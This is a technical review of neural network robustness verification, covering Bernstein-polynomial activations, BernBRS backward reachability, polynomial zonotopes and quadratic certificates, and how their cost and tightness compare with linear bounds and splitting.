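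These bounds can be exact on a small interval. In the paper's example, $z^3 + z^2 - z + 1$, the Bernstein coefficients on $[0.6, 0.8]$ run from 0.976 to 1.352, which is the polynomial's true range on that interval.

Between neurons, Bern-IBP uses ordinary interval arithmetic and loses the dependency. If we replace ReLU with the curve $\sigma(x) = (x+1)^2/4$ in the earlier example with the scores $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 0.5$, Bern-IBP fails as plain intervals did, with a lower bound of −0.5 on a margin that is always 0.5. In their robustness tests, Khedr and Shoukry bound each score separately and subtract the bounds. Treating the difference as a single output would fix this example with almost no extra computation.

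### Results on image classifiers

Khedr and Shoukry trained convolutional networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 adversarially, using images that an attack had altered. The table gives the percentage of test images that Bern-IBP certified and the percentage that the networks still classified correctly after a 100-step attack. The second percentage is an upper limit on what any sound verifier can certify.

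| Dataset | Parameters | Degree | $\epsilon$ | Certified | Survived attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 190,426 | 4 | 0.01 | 88.7 | 96.0 |
| MNIST | 190,426 | 4 | 0.03 | 72.1 | 92.5 |
| MNIST | 190,426 | 4 | 0.1 | 65.2 | 75.3 |
| MNIST | 905,882 | 2 | 0.01 | 80.2 | 95.4 |
| MNIST | 905,882 | 2 | 0.03 | 56.5 | 90.6 |
| MNIST | 905,882 | 2 | 0.1 | 72.4 | 78.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 258,626 | 6 | 1/255 | 27.7 | 33.5 |
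| CIFAR-10 | 258,626 | 6 | 2/255 | 33.5 | 35.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,235,994 | 4 | 1/255 | 28.6 | 42.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,235,994 | 4 | 2/255 | 14.7 | 36.7 |

The reported verification times range from 1.4 to 4.5 seconds. This is impressive for adversarially trained networks, which interval methods usually can't certify.

In two cases the certified share rises with $\epsilon$. This can't happen for a fixed network, because the larger box contains the smaller one. Khedr and Shoukry presumably trained a separate network for each $\epsilon$, although they list only one test accuracy per architecture.

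The only other verifier in this test was generic interval arithmetic, which ignores the Bernstein form and certified no images. The comparison shows that Bern-IBP is the right way to bound these networks, but not that they are easier to verify than ReLU networks. The bounds also do not always stay tight as the degree and $\epsilon$ grow, contrary to Khedr and Shoukry's claim. On MNIST networks with $\epsilon = 0.1$, the highest lower bound on the margin for any test image was −76.3 at degree 3 and −19.5 at degree 6, so Bern-IBP certified no images at either degree.

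They also trained a Bernstein controller and a ReLU controller for a simulated quadrotor on the same data. Over six steps, Bern-IBP overestimated the volume of the Bernstein controller's reachable sets by much less than CROWN and α-CROWN did for the ReLU controller.

### Training for certified robustness

Adversarial training rewards a network for surviving attacks. Certified training rewards it for having good bounds, by minimising

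$$(1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{clean}} + \lambda\,L_{\text{robust}}.$$

Here $L_{\text{clean}}$ is the usual classification loss, and $L_{\text{robust}}$ is the same loss computed from worst-case margins over the box. Khedr and Shoukry compute those margins with Bern-IBP and raise the weight $\lambda$ gradually over 100 passes through the data. Since every operation in Bern-IBP has a gradient almost everywhere, training can adjust both the network weights and the polynomial coefficients to tighten the bounds.

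They compared six architectures with the best results for ReLU networks in a benchmark by Li, Xie and Li, at two values of $\epsilon$ per dataset. On the three fully connected architectures, the Bernstein networks had the higher certified accuracy in 11 of 12 comparisons and tied in the other. On the three convolutional ones they won two, tied two and lost eight. The convolutional networks matter more, because they give the best result in every setting:

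| Setting | Best Bernstein network | Best ReLU network |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, $\epsilon = 0.1$ | 95% | 95% |
| MNIST, $\epsilon = 0.3$ | 82% | 88% |
| CIFAR-10, $\epsilon = 2/255$ | 49% | 51% |
| CIFAR-10, $\epsilon = 8/255$ | 37% | 38% |

The Bernstein networks also had an extra setting to tune, the polynomial degree, which ranged from 2 to 12. Khedr and Shoukry described these results as state of the art in their 2023 preprint, but in the version published in 2024 they say that they don't claim the best results on these datasets, since those usually require much longer training. So polynomial activations roughly match ReLU under a short, simple training schedule, but there is no evidence here that they beat it.

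### BernBRS: from outputs back to inputs

Albool and Shoukry's tool BernBRS solves the reverse problem for the same kind of network. Given a box of inputs and a target region of outputs, it returns an inner set of inputs that all reach the target and an outer set that contains every input in the box that does. If the target is the region where a rival class scores at least as high as the correct class, and the outer set is empty, the network is robust against that rival on that box.

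The tool first computes Bern-IBP's intervals and then encloses each activation between two parallel lines with the same slope as the chord between the curve's end points. To find how far to shift the lines, the tool subtracts the chord's slope from the Bernstein coefficients, as described earlier. For the curve $(x+1)^2/4$ on $[-1,1]$, the slope is 0.5 and the lines are $0.5x$ and $0.5x + 0.5$. Using the coefficients on each half of the interval raises the lower line to $0.5x + 0.25$. The lines are then 0.25 apart, the smallest gap possible for this slope.

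BernBRS then substitutes backwards through the layers, as CROWN does. Because the lines are parallel, the upper and lower bounds on an output have the same linear part. They differ by a constant, the gap:

$$U(x) - L(x) = \sum_j |\lambda_j|\, \beta_j ,$$

where $\beta_j$ is the distance between neuron $j$'s lines and $\lambda_j$ is the weight with which that neuron enters the output after substitution. Each term shows exactly how much of the gap one neuron causes.

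Backward contraction uses the target to shrink the neurons' ranges. For example, if the target requires $\sigma_1 + \sigma_2 \le 0.76$ and $\sigma_2$ is at least 0.4, then $\sigma_1$ is at most 0.36. If $\sigma_1 = (x+1)^2/4$, which increases on $[-1,1]$, this means $x \le 0.2$, and the tool discards the rest of the range. The tool inverts the curve by repeated halving and keeps the outer end of the last interval, so it never discards a valid input. It inverts a curve only if the coefficients guarantee that the curve is monotone. The tool alternates between contracting the ranges and recomputing the forward bounds, which are tighter on the smaller ranges.

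If the bounds are still inconclusive for a region, BernBRS splits it. Halving a neuron's range cuts $\beta_j$, and therefore that neuron's term, to about a quarter. Halving an input's range reduces many terms at once, but each only slightly if the network has many inputs. The tool estimates both effects and picks the better split. For a simulated robot with 17 inputs, 99.6% of the splits were on inputs.

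BernBRS can also split several neurons together. Most inputs give a neuron a value near the middle of its range, so BernBRS separates the part within four standard deviations of the mean from the two tails. For $p$ neurons, this creates at most $2p+1$ regions instead of $3^p$. BernBRS measures its results by volume, and the tails contain almost none, so it can leave them undecided with little effect. A robustness proof would have to settle the tails as well, because a single counterexample there would disprove robustness.

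Even with polynomial activations, BernBRS relies on linear bounds and splitting. The polynomials make each bounding line quick to compute and easy to prove valid, without the sampling that tanh required. The rest of the method would work for any activation function that parallel lines bound well.

### Results of BernBRS

The image tests used fully connected networks with up to 2.3 million parameters and activations of degree 9, on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a collection of traffic signs. Albool and Shoukry set the target so that about half of each box reaches it. The inner ratio is the volume of the inner set divided by the true volume, and the outer ratio is the true volume divided by the volume of the outer set. A ratio of 1 is exact, and an outer ratio of about 0.5 means the tool excluded almost nothing.

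Each network has two versions, one trained with certified training and the other with constrained training. Constrained training keeps the slope of every activation between 0.025 and 0.4 and limits how unevenly the weight matrices between hidden layers stretch different directions. The table gives average inner and outer ratios for networks with four hidden layers and $\epsilon = 8/255$.

| Dataset | Neurons per layer | Constrained training | Certified training |
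|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 0.63 / 0.72 | 0.70 / 0.83 |
| MNIST | 500 | 0.48 / 0.63 | 0.14 / 0.55 |
| GTSRB | 100 | 0.43 / 0.67 | 0.16 / 0.58 |
| GTSRB | 500 | 0.37 / 0.64 | 0.06 / 0.54 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 0.65 / 0.74 | 0.25 / 0.57 |
| CIFAR-10 | 500 | 0.48 / 0.68 | 0.02 / 0.51 |

No run took more than 176 seconds. Constrained training did better in five of the six rows, so polynomial activations alone don't make a network easy to analyse. The certified training was also weak, with a target $\epsilon$ of only 0.001 to 0.01, compared with 0.031 in the test.

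The baseline used CROWN's linear bounds and split only the inputs. Its inner set was empty in all 108 runs, and its outer set was the whole box in 105. But it typically made 4,095 splits, which is only enough to halve about 12 of the 784 or 3,072 inputs once each, so it had little chance of doing better. Much of BernBRS's advantage probably comes from splitting neurons. Albool and Shoukry left out the two strongest competing methods, INVPROP and PREMAP, because they support only ReLU networks.

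One of two case studies beyond image classifiers used a running robot in a simulator. Albool and Shoukry merged up to 20 control steps, with linearized physics, into a single network of 40 layers. Neurons that only pass the state along cause no error, because the identity function is a Bernstein polynomial with evenly spaced coefficients.

The other concerned TinyBERT, a small language model that classified sentences as positive or negative. Albool and Shoukry trained a Bernstein network to imitate its last block, and the resulting classifications matched TinyBERT's on 99.2% of the test sentences. They then varied one word in each of 43 sentences, and BernBRS proved that 6,320 of the 6,321 replacement words leave the imitation's classification unchanged. TinyBERT's own classification stayed the same for all 6,321, but this was tested on those words rather than proved.

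### Networks that are polynomials by construction

Some networks have no activation functions at all, and get their nonlinearity by multiplying layers together. A typical version starts from $y_1 = U_1 x$ and computes

$$y_k = (U_k x) \circ y_{k-1} + y_{k-1},$$

where the $U_k$ are weight matrices and $\circ$ multiplies entry by entry. Each step raises the degree by one instead of multiplying it, so after $N$ steps the output is a polynomial of degree $N$ in the inputs.

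Abad Rocamora, Sahin and colleagues (2022), in *Sound and Complete Verification of Polynomial Networks*, note that the splitting methods for ReLU networks don't carry over trivially. Splitting a ReLU at zero leaves two linear pieces, but a product of two varying quantities stays nonlinear however small the pieces are. Instead they split the input box and bound the margin $g$ on each part by α-convexification, which has nothing to do with α-CROWN. It adds a term that is never positive inside the box:

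$$g_\alpha(x) = g(x) + \alpha \sum_i (x_i - l_i)(x_i - u_i).$$

The minimum of $g_\alpha$ is therefore a lower bound on $g$. If $\alpha$ is large enough, $g_\alpha$ is convex, so standard optimisation finds its minimum. It is enough for $\alpha$ to be half the absolute value of the most negative eigenvalue that $g$'s matrix of second derivatives has anywhere in the box. For $g = x_1x_2$ on $[-1,1]^2$, that eigenvalue is −1. With $\alpha = \tfrac12$ we get $g_\alpha = \tfrac12(x_1+x_2)^2 - 1$, whose minimum of −1 is also the minimum of $g$.

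The added term lowers $g$ by at most $\alpha d\epsilon^2$ on a box of radius $\epsilon$ with $d$ inputs. Halving every side of the box divides this maximum error by four, but it starts at $7.84\,\alpha$ for an MNIST image ($d = 784$) with $\epsilon = 0.1$.

*Sound and Complete Verification of Polynomial Networks* proves that always halving the widest side makes the bounds converge to the true minimum. The proof also covers plain interval bounds, so convergence is not a reason to prefer the convex method. The procedure ends with a certificate if the true minimum is positive and with a counterexample if it is negative, but it may never end if the minimum is exactly zero. Khedr and Shoukry cite this work as related but don't compare it with theirs, so it is unclear which kind of polynomial network is easier to certify.

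### What it costs to change the network

This approach doesn't help with a network that is already in use, because its owner would have to train a replacement. Keeping the ranges up to date adds 0.2 to 5 times the ordinary training time, depending on the polynomial's degree and the network's size. The replacement may also be less accurate. Khedr and Shoukry's adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks classified only 46.8% and 54.7% of unaltered images correctly. Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy by itself, though, so the polynomial activations may not be the cause. The comparison with certified ReLU networks doesn't include accuracy on unaltered images, so it can't show whether they are.

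A ReLU network also has to be retrained to reach high certified accuracy, and it usually loses accuracy on unaltered data, so retraining is not a drawback specific to polynomial networks when high certified accuracy is the goal. But this only makes the two approaches equal in that respect, and the best certified accuracies above are tied or slightly favour ReLU. Imitating an existing network with a polynomial one, as with TinyBERT, avoids replacing the original, but the proof then covers only the imitation.

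The case for polynomial activations is stronger when a new network has to be built anyway. In *RampoNN*, Tsujio, Al Faruque and Shoukry (2025) search control software for sequences of decisions that could drive a physical system into danger. They use Bernstein networks to model the system and to score how safe its behaviour is. Tsujio and colleagues report that using bounds on this score to skip groups of provably safe sequences speeds up the search by up to 98.27%. The safety proof holds only if the model's error stays within a limit the user supplies. *Bern2Edge* (2026) describes a compiler that turns Bernstein networks into hardware designs and symbolic rules. Networks that run on encrypted data, like those of Kern and colleagues, need polynomial activations in any case.

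## Does a higher degree give tighter bounds than splitting in the same time?

A polynomial bound is often tighter than a single linear bound on the same network. But linear bounds are faster to compute, and a linear verifier can use the time saved for splitting, so a fair comparison gives both methods the same amount of time. Hardly any published tests do this on networks with ReLU, sigmoid or tanh activations. The clearest is on image classifiers, and its results favour combining quadratic certificates with linear bounds and splitting.

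### One margin, two methods

The earlier example had the margin $2.25 - s$, where $s = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$ and both inputs range over $[-1,1]$. Splitting proved the exact minimum, 0.25, with five linear bounds. What degree is needed to prove that the margin is positive without splitting?

Suppose we replace each ReLU by its Bernstein polynomial of degree $n$ on $[-2,2]$, which lies above the ReLU. The resulting bound on $s$ is convex, so it is largest at a corner of the box, where one neuron receives 2 and the other receives 0. The bound there is $2 + B_n(0)$, and the proof works only if $B_n(0) < 0.25$. For degrees 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, $B_n(0)$ is 0.5, 0.375, 0.313, 0.273 and 0.246, so the proof needs degree 10.

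Best uniform polynomials, shifted up by their largest error, do much better. At degree 4 they give $s \le 2.16$, which proves a margin of 0.09, compared with the exact margin of 0.25 that splitting gives. A polynomial in two variables has 15 coefficients at degree 4, as many as five linear functions, and 66 at degree 10. The verifier still has to find the polynomial's maximum over the box.

Splitting does well here because each split removes one ReLU's error completely, and there are only two neurons to split. With 40 undecided neurons that all affect the margin, there could be up to $2^{40}$ subproblems, about a trillion, while a polynomial method would still make one pass. Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* that linear bounds with splitting typically become less effective as the perturbation set grows,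 because more neurons are undecided and each relaxation is looser. Wide ranges are therefore a reason to consider a higher degree even for ReLU, if the polynomials can capture how the neurons behave jointly.

### Where a higher degree should pay off

For smooth activation functions, splitting never removes the error completely, and a higher degree reduces it quickly. On $[-2,2]$, the best cubic for tanh leaves a remainder 0.09 wide, compared with 0.40 for the best line. A separate line on each quarter of the range does about as well as the cubic. For a single neuron, four linear bounds are probably quicker to compute than one cubic, but splitting three such neurons together gives 64 combinations of quarters to bound.

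The gain from a higher degree depends on the range. On $[-0.5, 0.5]$, the best line for tanh leaves a remainder only about 0.02 wide, so a cubic can improve on it only slightly. On very wide ranges, the polynomials converge slowly, as they did for the sigmoid on $[-10,10]$. A moderately higher degree therefore helps most on ranges between these extremes.

The number of inputs also matters. If the activations are smooth, halving every side of the input box divides the gap between the linear bounds by about four, so cutting a box with $d$ inputs into $N$ equal boxes divides the gap by roughly $N^{2/d}$. With 100 boxes, the gap shrinks by a factor of 100 for two inputs and 10 for four inputs, but by only about 1% for the 784 inputs of an MNIST image. Input splitting therefore works best with few inputs. Polynomials do too, because even a general quadratic in 784 variables has more than 300,000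 terms.

With few inputs, whether a higher degree is better than splitting depends on how accurate the bound has to be. Suppose that, for a smooth network with two inputs, each additional degree halves the error. Reducing the error of a linear bound by a factor of 10 then takes either a polynomial of degree 5, with 21 coefficients, or splitting the input region into ten boxes with linear bounds, which have 30 coefficients in total. A factor of 10,000 takes degree 15, with 136 coefficients, or 10,000 boxes. This estimate is biased toward the polynomials because it ignores how remainders grow from layer to layer. More importantly, a robustness certificate requires only a positive bound, so high accuracy is useful mainly when the true margin is close to zero.

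### BERN-NN and the average gap

The most direct published comparison of higher-degree and linear bounds is the test of BERN-NN by Fatnassi, Khedr and colleagues. They first used random networks with two to four inputs and two hidden layers of 20 neurons. At degree 4, BERN-NN's enclosures had on average 10% less volume than α-CROWN's and took 25% less time to compute.

The networks should have suited the Bernstein enclosure. Their weights and biases were drawn uniformly from $[-5,5]$, and the input boxes were centred at zero and at least 10 wide, so most neurons in the first layer were probably undecided, with nearly symmetric ranges. On a symmetric range, the Bernstein enclosure of degree 4 has 62% less area than the region between CROWN's two lines. Only 10% of that advantage at a single neuron remained at the output.

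The second test used six controller networks at degree 2. The table gives the average volume over five input boxes, with the average time in brackets. The first linear method, symbolic interval analysis, makes a single pass with fixed slopes.

| Benchmark | Inputs | Hidden layers | Symbolic intervals | α-CROWN | BERN-NN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 20, 20 | 2.54 (0.01 s) | 3.10 (2.90 s) | 1.62 (0.84 s) |
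| 2 | 2 | 20, 20 | 6.05 (0.02 s) | 5.50 (3.49 s) | 5.40 (1.30 s) |
| 3 | 2 | 20, 20 | 1.02 (0.01 s) | 0.73 (3.54 s) | 0.81 (1.09 s) |
| 4 | 3 | 20, 20 | 9.41 (0.01 s) | 17.04 (3.13 s) | 6.21 (1.15 s) |
| 5 | 3 | 100, 100 | 53.38 (0.02 s) | 77.72 (3.80 s) | 35.85 (41.7 s) |
| 6 | 4 | 20, 20, 20 | 2.03 (0.02 s) | 2.40 (4.10 s) | 1.38 (3.25 s) |

BERN-NN's bounds had the smallest volume on every benchmark except the third, where α-CROWN's were tighter. A higher degree doesn't guarantee tighter bounds, since those from POLAR, the other polynomial tool in the test, had volumes 3 to 18 times as large as those from symbolic intervals.

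On benchmarks 1, 4, 5 and 6, α-CROWN's bounds are looser than those from symbolic intervals, which is odd because α-CROWN can choose the same slopes. This casts doubt on how Fatnassi, Khedr and colleagues set up the baseline, but their tightness measure might also explain the result. Their volume is the average gap between the upper and lower bounding functions over the input box, whereas α-CROWN tunes its slopes to improve the worst-case bound on the output, which can make the average gap larger.

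A relaxation with a smaller volume can give a worse certificate, even for a single ReLU. On $[-1,2]$, the upper line is $\tfrac23(x+1)$. With the parallel lower line $\tfrac23x$, which symbolic interval analysis uses, the gap is 0.67 everywhere and the lower bound on the output is −0.67. α-CROWN would set the lower line's slope to 0, which makes the average gap 1 but gives a lower bound of 0, the exact minimum. The parallel lines are therefore a third tighter by volume but give the worse lower bound. The same can happen with curved bounds. For $|x|$ on $[-1,1]$, the quadratic strip from earlier is only a quarter as high as the linear one, but it gives the looser range. The volumes therefore don't show which tool would certify more properties, and Fatnassi, Khedr and colleagues don't report that count.

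The linear methods did not split either. In the 0.84 seconds BERN-NN took on benchmark 1, symbolic intervals could have run 84 times, enough to cut the input box into a 9 × 9 grid. A first-layer neuron changes sign along a straight line, which passes through at most 17 of the 81 cells. The neuron has a relaxation gap only in those cells, where its range is a ninth as wide and its gap is a ninth as large. If its range over the whole box was centred at zero, its average gap falls to about 2% of the original. The effect on second-layer neurons is harder to predict, but BERN-NN reduced the volume on this benchmark by only 36% relative to symbolic intervals, so splitting would probably have done better in the same time.

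Using a GPU favors splitting even more. According to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), α,β-CROWN can process tens of thousands of subdomains at once. The networks in the first three benchmarks have only 460 weights each, so start-up and repeated tuning must have taken most of α-CROWN's 3 seconds. Bounding thousands of subdomains in one batch might have taken little longer than bounding one.

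### Polynomial zonotopes on ACAS Xu

Kochdumper and colleagues did allow splitting for both their own tool and its rivals. They added recursive input splitting to polynomial zonotopes and compared the result with 13 tools from the 2021 and 2022 verification competitions, on five pairs of a network and a property from the ACAS Xu aircraft benchmark. They ran their tool on the machine the competition had used and took the other tools' times from its published results. The table below compares their tool with nnenum, the fastest rival on most of these pairs, and with the competition's winner, which they list as CROWN.

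| Network, property | Polynomial zonotopes | nnenum | CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9, 1 | 0.31 s | 0.41 s | 1.37 s |
| 2.3, 4 | 0.16 s | 0.06 s | 0.95 s |
| 3.5, 3 | 0.32 s | 0.05 s | 0.37 s |
| 4.5, 4 | 0.16 s | 0.08 s | 0.35 s |
| 5.6, 3 | 0.43 s | 0.08 s | 0.63 s |

Polynomial zonotopes beat CROWN on all five queries and nnenum on one. Kochdumper and colleagues conclude only that their method is about as fast as the best competitor on some problems, which is a fair conclusion.

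These times are so short, though, that they may reflect start-up more than bounding. Marabou took between 0.57 and 0.66 seconds on every query, and another verifier, ERAN, took between 1.82 and 1.91 seconds on four of them. Such uniform times suggest a fixed overhead. The queries were also easy, since nine of the 13 rivals verified all five.

The bigger problem is that the test doesn't isolate the effect of the degree. The tool used quadratics only in the first two layers, and it split the input box whenever the bounds were too loose. The table doesn't compare it with the same program using linear approximations in every layer, which would be an ordinary zonotope verifier with splitting. Polynomial zonotopes are part of the tool CORA, whose team entered the 2025 competition with ordinary zonotopes, splitting and a GPU. That choice is weak evidence that quadratics aren't worth the time on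 such benchmarks.

### Quadratic certificates

Sum-of-squares methods are the strongest candidates for tight bounds, because they can use facts about several neurons at once. Newton and Papachristodoulou obtained nearly exact bounds on a small ReLU network, which is evidence of tightness but little evidence about time. They compare their method with DeepSDP in a plot, without numerical bounds, so one can't calculate how much the gap shrank.

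The test was also fairly easy. Both inputs ranged over $[5,15]$, and the weights came from a Gaussian distribution. If we ignore the biases, a first-layer neuron is undecided only if its two weights have opposite signs and neither is more than three times the size of the other. That happens for about 30% of neurons.

Newton and Papachristodoulou included neither CROWN nor any splitting method, although they say CROWN computes the initial ranges better than interval arithmetic. With only two inputs, splitting would have been a strong alternative. If a linear bound takes 0.02 seconds per box, a minute is enough to bound 3,000 boxes, which would divide each side of the input box into more than 50 parts.

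Chiu and colleagues add the competing method that was missing, and they test on image classifiers. They build on *SDP-CROWN*, which derives linear bounds from quadratic relations between neurons.

The original SDP-CROWN encloses the inputs of each layer's neurons in an ellipsoid whose axes are parallel to the coordinate axes. This is loose when the weight matrix tilts the set and stretches it unevenly. Chiu and colleagues keep the tilted ellipsoid and also let the verifier tune the slopes of the linear bounds freely. Checking such a bound exactly would require a large semidefinite program, so they instead check a stricter condition on the diagonal entry and the weighted sizes of the other entries in each row of a matrix. A GPU can evaluate this condition quickly, and any bound that meets it is valid.

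The table gives the percentage of images verified and the average time on five networks trained without limits on their Lipschitz constants. The linear method used for comparison is BICCOS, which combines linear bounds, splitting and cutting planes. All methods that split had a limit of 150 seconds per image. The attack column gives an upper bound on the percentage of images that any sound verifier could certify.

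| Network | Radius | Survived attack | BICCOS | Quadratic certificates | With splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, CNN-small NOR | 0.15 | 98 | 30.5 (112 s) | 69 (10 s) | 86.5 (27 s) |
| MNIST, CNN-small ADV | 0.25 | 98.5 | 3.5 (147 s) | 90.5 (4 s) | 96.5 (7 s) |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-small NOR | 8/255 | 75.5 | 25 (104 s) | 51.5 (21 s) | 61.5 (40 s) |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv | 32/255 | 63.5 | 13.5 (123 s) | 39.5 (25 s) | 49 (49 s) |
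| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv4 | 32/255 | 53 | 13.5 (116 s) | 37.5 (21 s) | 42 (43 s) |

The strongest evidence for going beyond degree 1 is that, without any splitting, the quadratic certificates verified between two and 26 times as many images as BICCOS, in less time. Adding splitting raised the share of images verified further on all five networks, so the two techniques complement each other. The baseline is credible because the new method comes from the group that develops α,β-CROWN and BICCOS. The group left out GCP-CROWN, another source of cutting planes, because it can't generate proper cuts for this kind of perturbation.

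Much of the advantage depends on the perturbation set being a Euclidean ball, as with the original SDP-CROWN. The MNIST ball of radius 0.25 contains only boxes with $\epsilon$ up to 0.009, while box-based tests commonly use $\epsilon = 0.1$ or more. Chiu and colleagues describe an extension to other shapes, but their main results cover only balls.

No work from 2025 or 2026 seems to compare Bernstein polynomials, Taylor models or polynomial zonotopes with a splitting verifier on standard image classifiers. The image results of Khedr and Shoukry and of Albool and Shoukry are for networks with polynomial activations, and a ReLU verifier can't take such networks as input.

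### The missing experiment

A fair comparison would run each method on the same networks and properties, with the same hardware and time limit, and count the properties each one proves. Recording the best lower bound on the margin after 1, 10 and 100 seconds would also show whether a slow polynomial bound eventually becomes tighter than the bound obtained from many fast linear ones. Start-up time should be reported separately because it can exceed the computing time on small networks.

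The linear method in the comparison should be a tuned, complete verifier. BERN-NN's test used only the bounding step of α-CROWN, without the splitting and cutting planes of the full α,β-CROWN. The full tool also uses mixed integer programming for smaller networks, as its developers describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026). BERN-NN's controllers have 40 to 200 hidden neurons, small enough that this option might have solved them exactly.

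An experiment that measures the effect of the degree should change nothing else. Shmuel and Katz tested multi-neuron linear bounds this way, replacing only the first bounding step in Marabou and keeping its search, machines and time limit. On 36 queries about a network with sigmoid and leaky ReLU activations (leaky ReLU has a small slope for negative inputs instead of none), the number solved rose from 18 to 27. A polynomial bounding step could be tested in the same place.

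Existing polynomial tools also make it easy to lower the degree. Running each tool at degrees 1, 2 and 3, with and without splitting, would separate the effect of the degree from that of splitting while keeping the code the same. The benchmarks should include ReLU networks, where splitting has the advantage in theory, and sigmoid or tanh networks with few inputs and small margins, where a higher degree is most likely to outperform splitting.

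## How the cost grows with inputs, depth and degree

A linear bound on a neuron has one coefficient per input plus a constant, however deep the network is. This is 6 numbers for the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, which have five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons, and 785 for a network that takes an MNIST image. Bounds of higher degree have more coefficients, and for most of them the number also grows with depth. This growth limits which networks a polynomial method can handle. The counts in this section were calculated for this report unless a source is named.

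Throughout, $n$ is the number of inputs that can vary. If only one pixel of an image may change, $n = 1$.

### Bernstein tensors

With a ReLU curve of degree $L$, BERN-NN's polynomials reach degree $L^k$ in each input after $k$ hidden layers. The coefficient tensor then has $L^k + 1$ entries along each of its $n$ axes, so one polynomial has

$$(L^k + 1)^n$$

coefficients. For $L = 2$ this gives:

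| Hidden layers | Degree | 2 inputs | 5 inputs | 10 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 9 | 243 | 59,049 |
| 2 | 4 | 25 | 3,125 | 9.8 million |
| 3 | 8 | 81 | 59,049 | 3.5 billion |
| 6 | 64 | 4,225 | 1.16 billion | $1.3 \times 10^{18}$ |

For an ACAS Xu network, each polynomial has $65^5$, or 1.16 billion, coefficients, which take up 4.6 GB at four bytes each. BERN-NN keeps two polynomials for each of the 50 neurons in the last hidden layer, so that layer requires 464 GB. The graphics card used in the BERN-NN experiments has 11 GB. Raising the degree $L$ of the activation approximations from 2 to 3 would increase the count to 207 trillion coefficients per polynomial.

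For a 784-pixel MNIST image, a single hidden layer requires $3^{784}$ coefficients, about $10^{374}$. The method fails even before the first ReLU, because BERN-NN stores a single input $x_1$ as a tensor with two entries along every axis, for a total of $2^{784}$ entries, about $10^{236}$.

Much of this size comes from the tensor format. The total degree of a term is the sum of its exponents. A polynomial in $n$ variables whose terms have total degree at most $D$ has at most $\binom{n+D}{n}$ terms. For ACAS Xu after six layers, this bound is 11.2 million, about a hundredth of the tensor's size. For MNIST after one layer it is 308,505, which a computer can store easily. The tensor includes entries for terms like $x_1^{64}x_2^{64}x_3^{64}x_4^{64}x_5^{64}$, which has a total degree of 320, although no term in the network's polynomials can have a total degree above 64. The benefit of the larger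 format is the enclosure property.

### Timing tests of BERN-NN

Fatnassi, Khedr and colleagues measured how the running time depends on the number of inputs $n$, using 50 random networks with two hidden layers of 20 neurons and $L = 2$. The time rose linearly for small $n$ and faster beyond seven inputs, likely because of how quickly the tensors grow. With seven inputs, the 40 polynomials of the second layer have about 3 million coefficients in total, so fixed overheads probably take most of the time. With ten inputs, they have 391 million. Fatnassi, Khedr and colleagues conclude that the tool suits many control applications, which is reasonable because many controllers have few inputs.

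In a test of depth, the networks had two inputs and 20 neurons per layer, and the running time grew almost linearly with the number of hidden layers. This can't continue for long, because each new layer doubles the degree and so roughly quadruples the number of entries in a tensor with two axes. The effect doesn't show in shallow networks because their tensors are too small, with only 1,089 entries each after five layers.

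Width has a large effect on running time because each weight multiplies a whole tensor. On the two controller benchmarks with three inputs, going from 20 to 100 neurons per layer multiplied BERN-NN's time by 36 and the number of weights between the hidden layers by 25. Several GPUs could share the neurons of a layer, but Fatnassi, Khedr and colleagues found that the time spent copying tensors between GPUs cancels the gain unless the network is very large.

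The best-known scaling result for BERN-NN is that it can process random networks with more than 1,000 neurons in less than two minutes. The networks were built by adding layers of 100 neurons, but the paper does not state the number of inputs or whether any polynomials were linearized. Ten such layers at $L = 2$ give a degree of 1,024. The 200 polynomials of the last layer would then take 0.8 GB with two inputs, which fits on the card, but 861 GB with three. So either the networks had at most two inputs or the tool linearized some polynomials, and the test gives little evidence about networks with many inputs.

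### Generators of polynomial zonotopes

Polynomial zonotopes avoid the tensor by storing only the terms that occur. Their growth follows from the formula that Kochdumper and colleagues give for applying a quadratic. If a set has $h$ dependent generators, the result keeps those and adds $h$ squares and $h(h-1)/2$ products, for a total of

$$\frac{h(h+3)}{2}.$$

The five inputs of ACAS Xu therefore become 20 dependent generators after the first hidden layer and 230 after the second. Many of the 230 have equal exponents, and merging them leaves 125. With merging, there are 1,286 after a third quadratic layer and 11.2 million after a sixth. The last figure matches the earlier count because the terms are the same, apart from the constant. An MNIST image has 308,504 dependent generators after one layer and could have 15.9 billion after two, even with merging.

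The independent generators, which represent approximation errors, grow even faster on ACAS Xu. A quadratic turns $q$ of them into

$$\frac{q(q+3)}{2} + hq,$$

because the method gives every product that contains an error its own new factor. Each undecided neuron then adds one more. If all neurons are undecided and the tool never reduces the set, the count develops as follows:

- After the first layer there are 50 independent generators, one error per neuron.
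- In the second layer, the 50 errors turn into 1,325, their products with the 20 dependent generators add 1,000, and the layer's own errors add 50. The total is 2,375.
- After the third layer the total is about 3.1 million.

Merging doesn't help here, because no two independent generators share a factor.

### Matrices in sum-of-squares certificates

At relaxation order $\omega$, a problem with $N$ variables leads to a matrix with $\binom{N+\omega}{\omega}$ rows. Magron and Wang (2022), in *Sparse Polynomial Optimization*, describe this growth as the reason why such methods scale badly. In the exact formulation of a ReLU network, $N$ includes a variable for every neuron. ACAS Xu has 5 inputs and 300 hidden neurons, so $N = 305$:

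| Relaxation order | Rows of the matrix |
|---|---|
| 1 | 306 |
| 2 | 46,971 |
| 3 | 4,822,356 |

The number of unknowns is also an obstacle. Chen and colleagues give it as $\binom{N+2\omega}{2\omega}$ for the equivalent moment problem, which is 373 million for ACAS Xu at order 2. Interior-point solvers, the standard tools for semidefinite programs, typically solve a linear system of about that size at every step. For MNIST, the 784 inputs alone give the matrix 308,505 rows at order 2.

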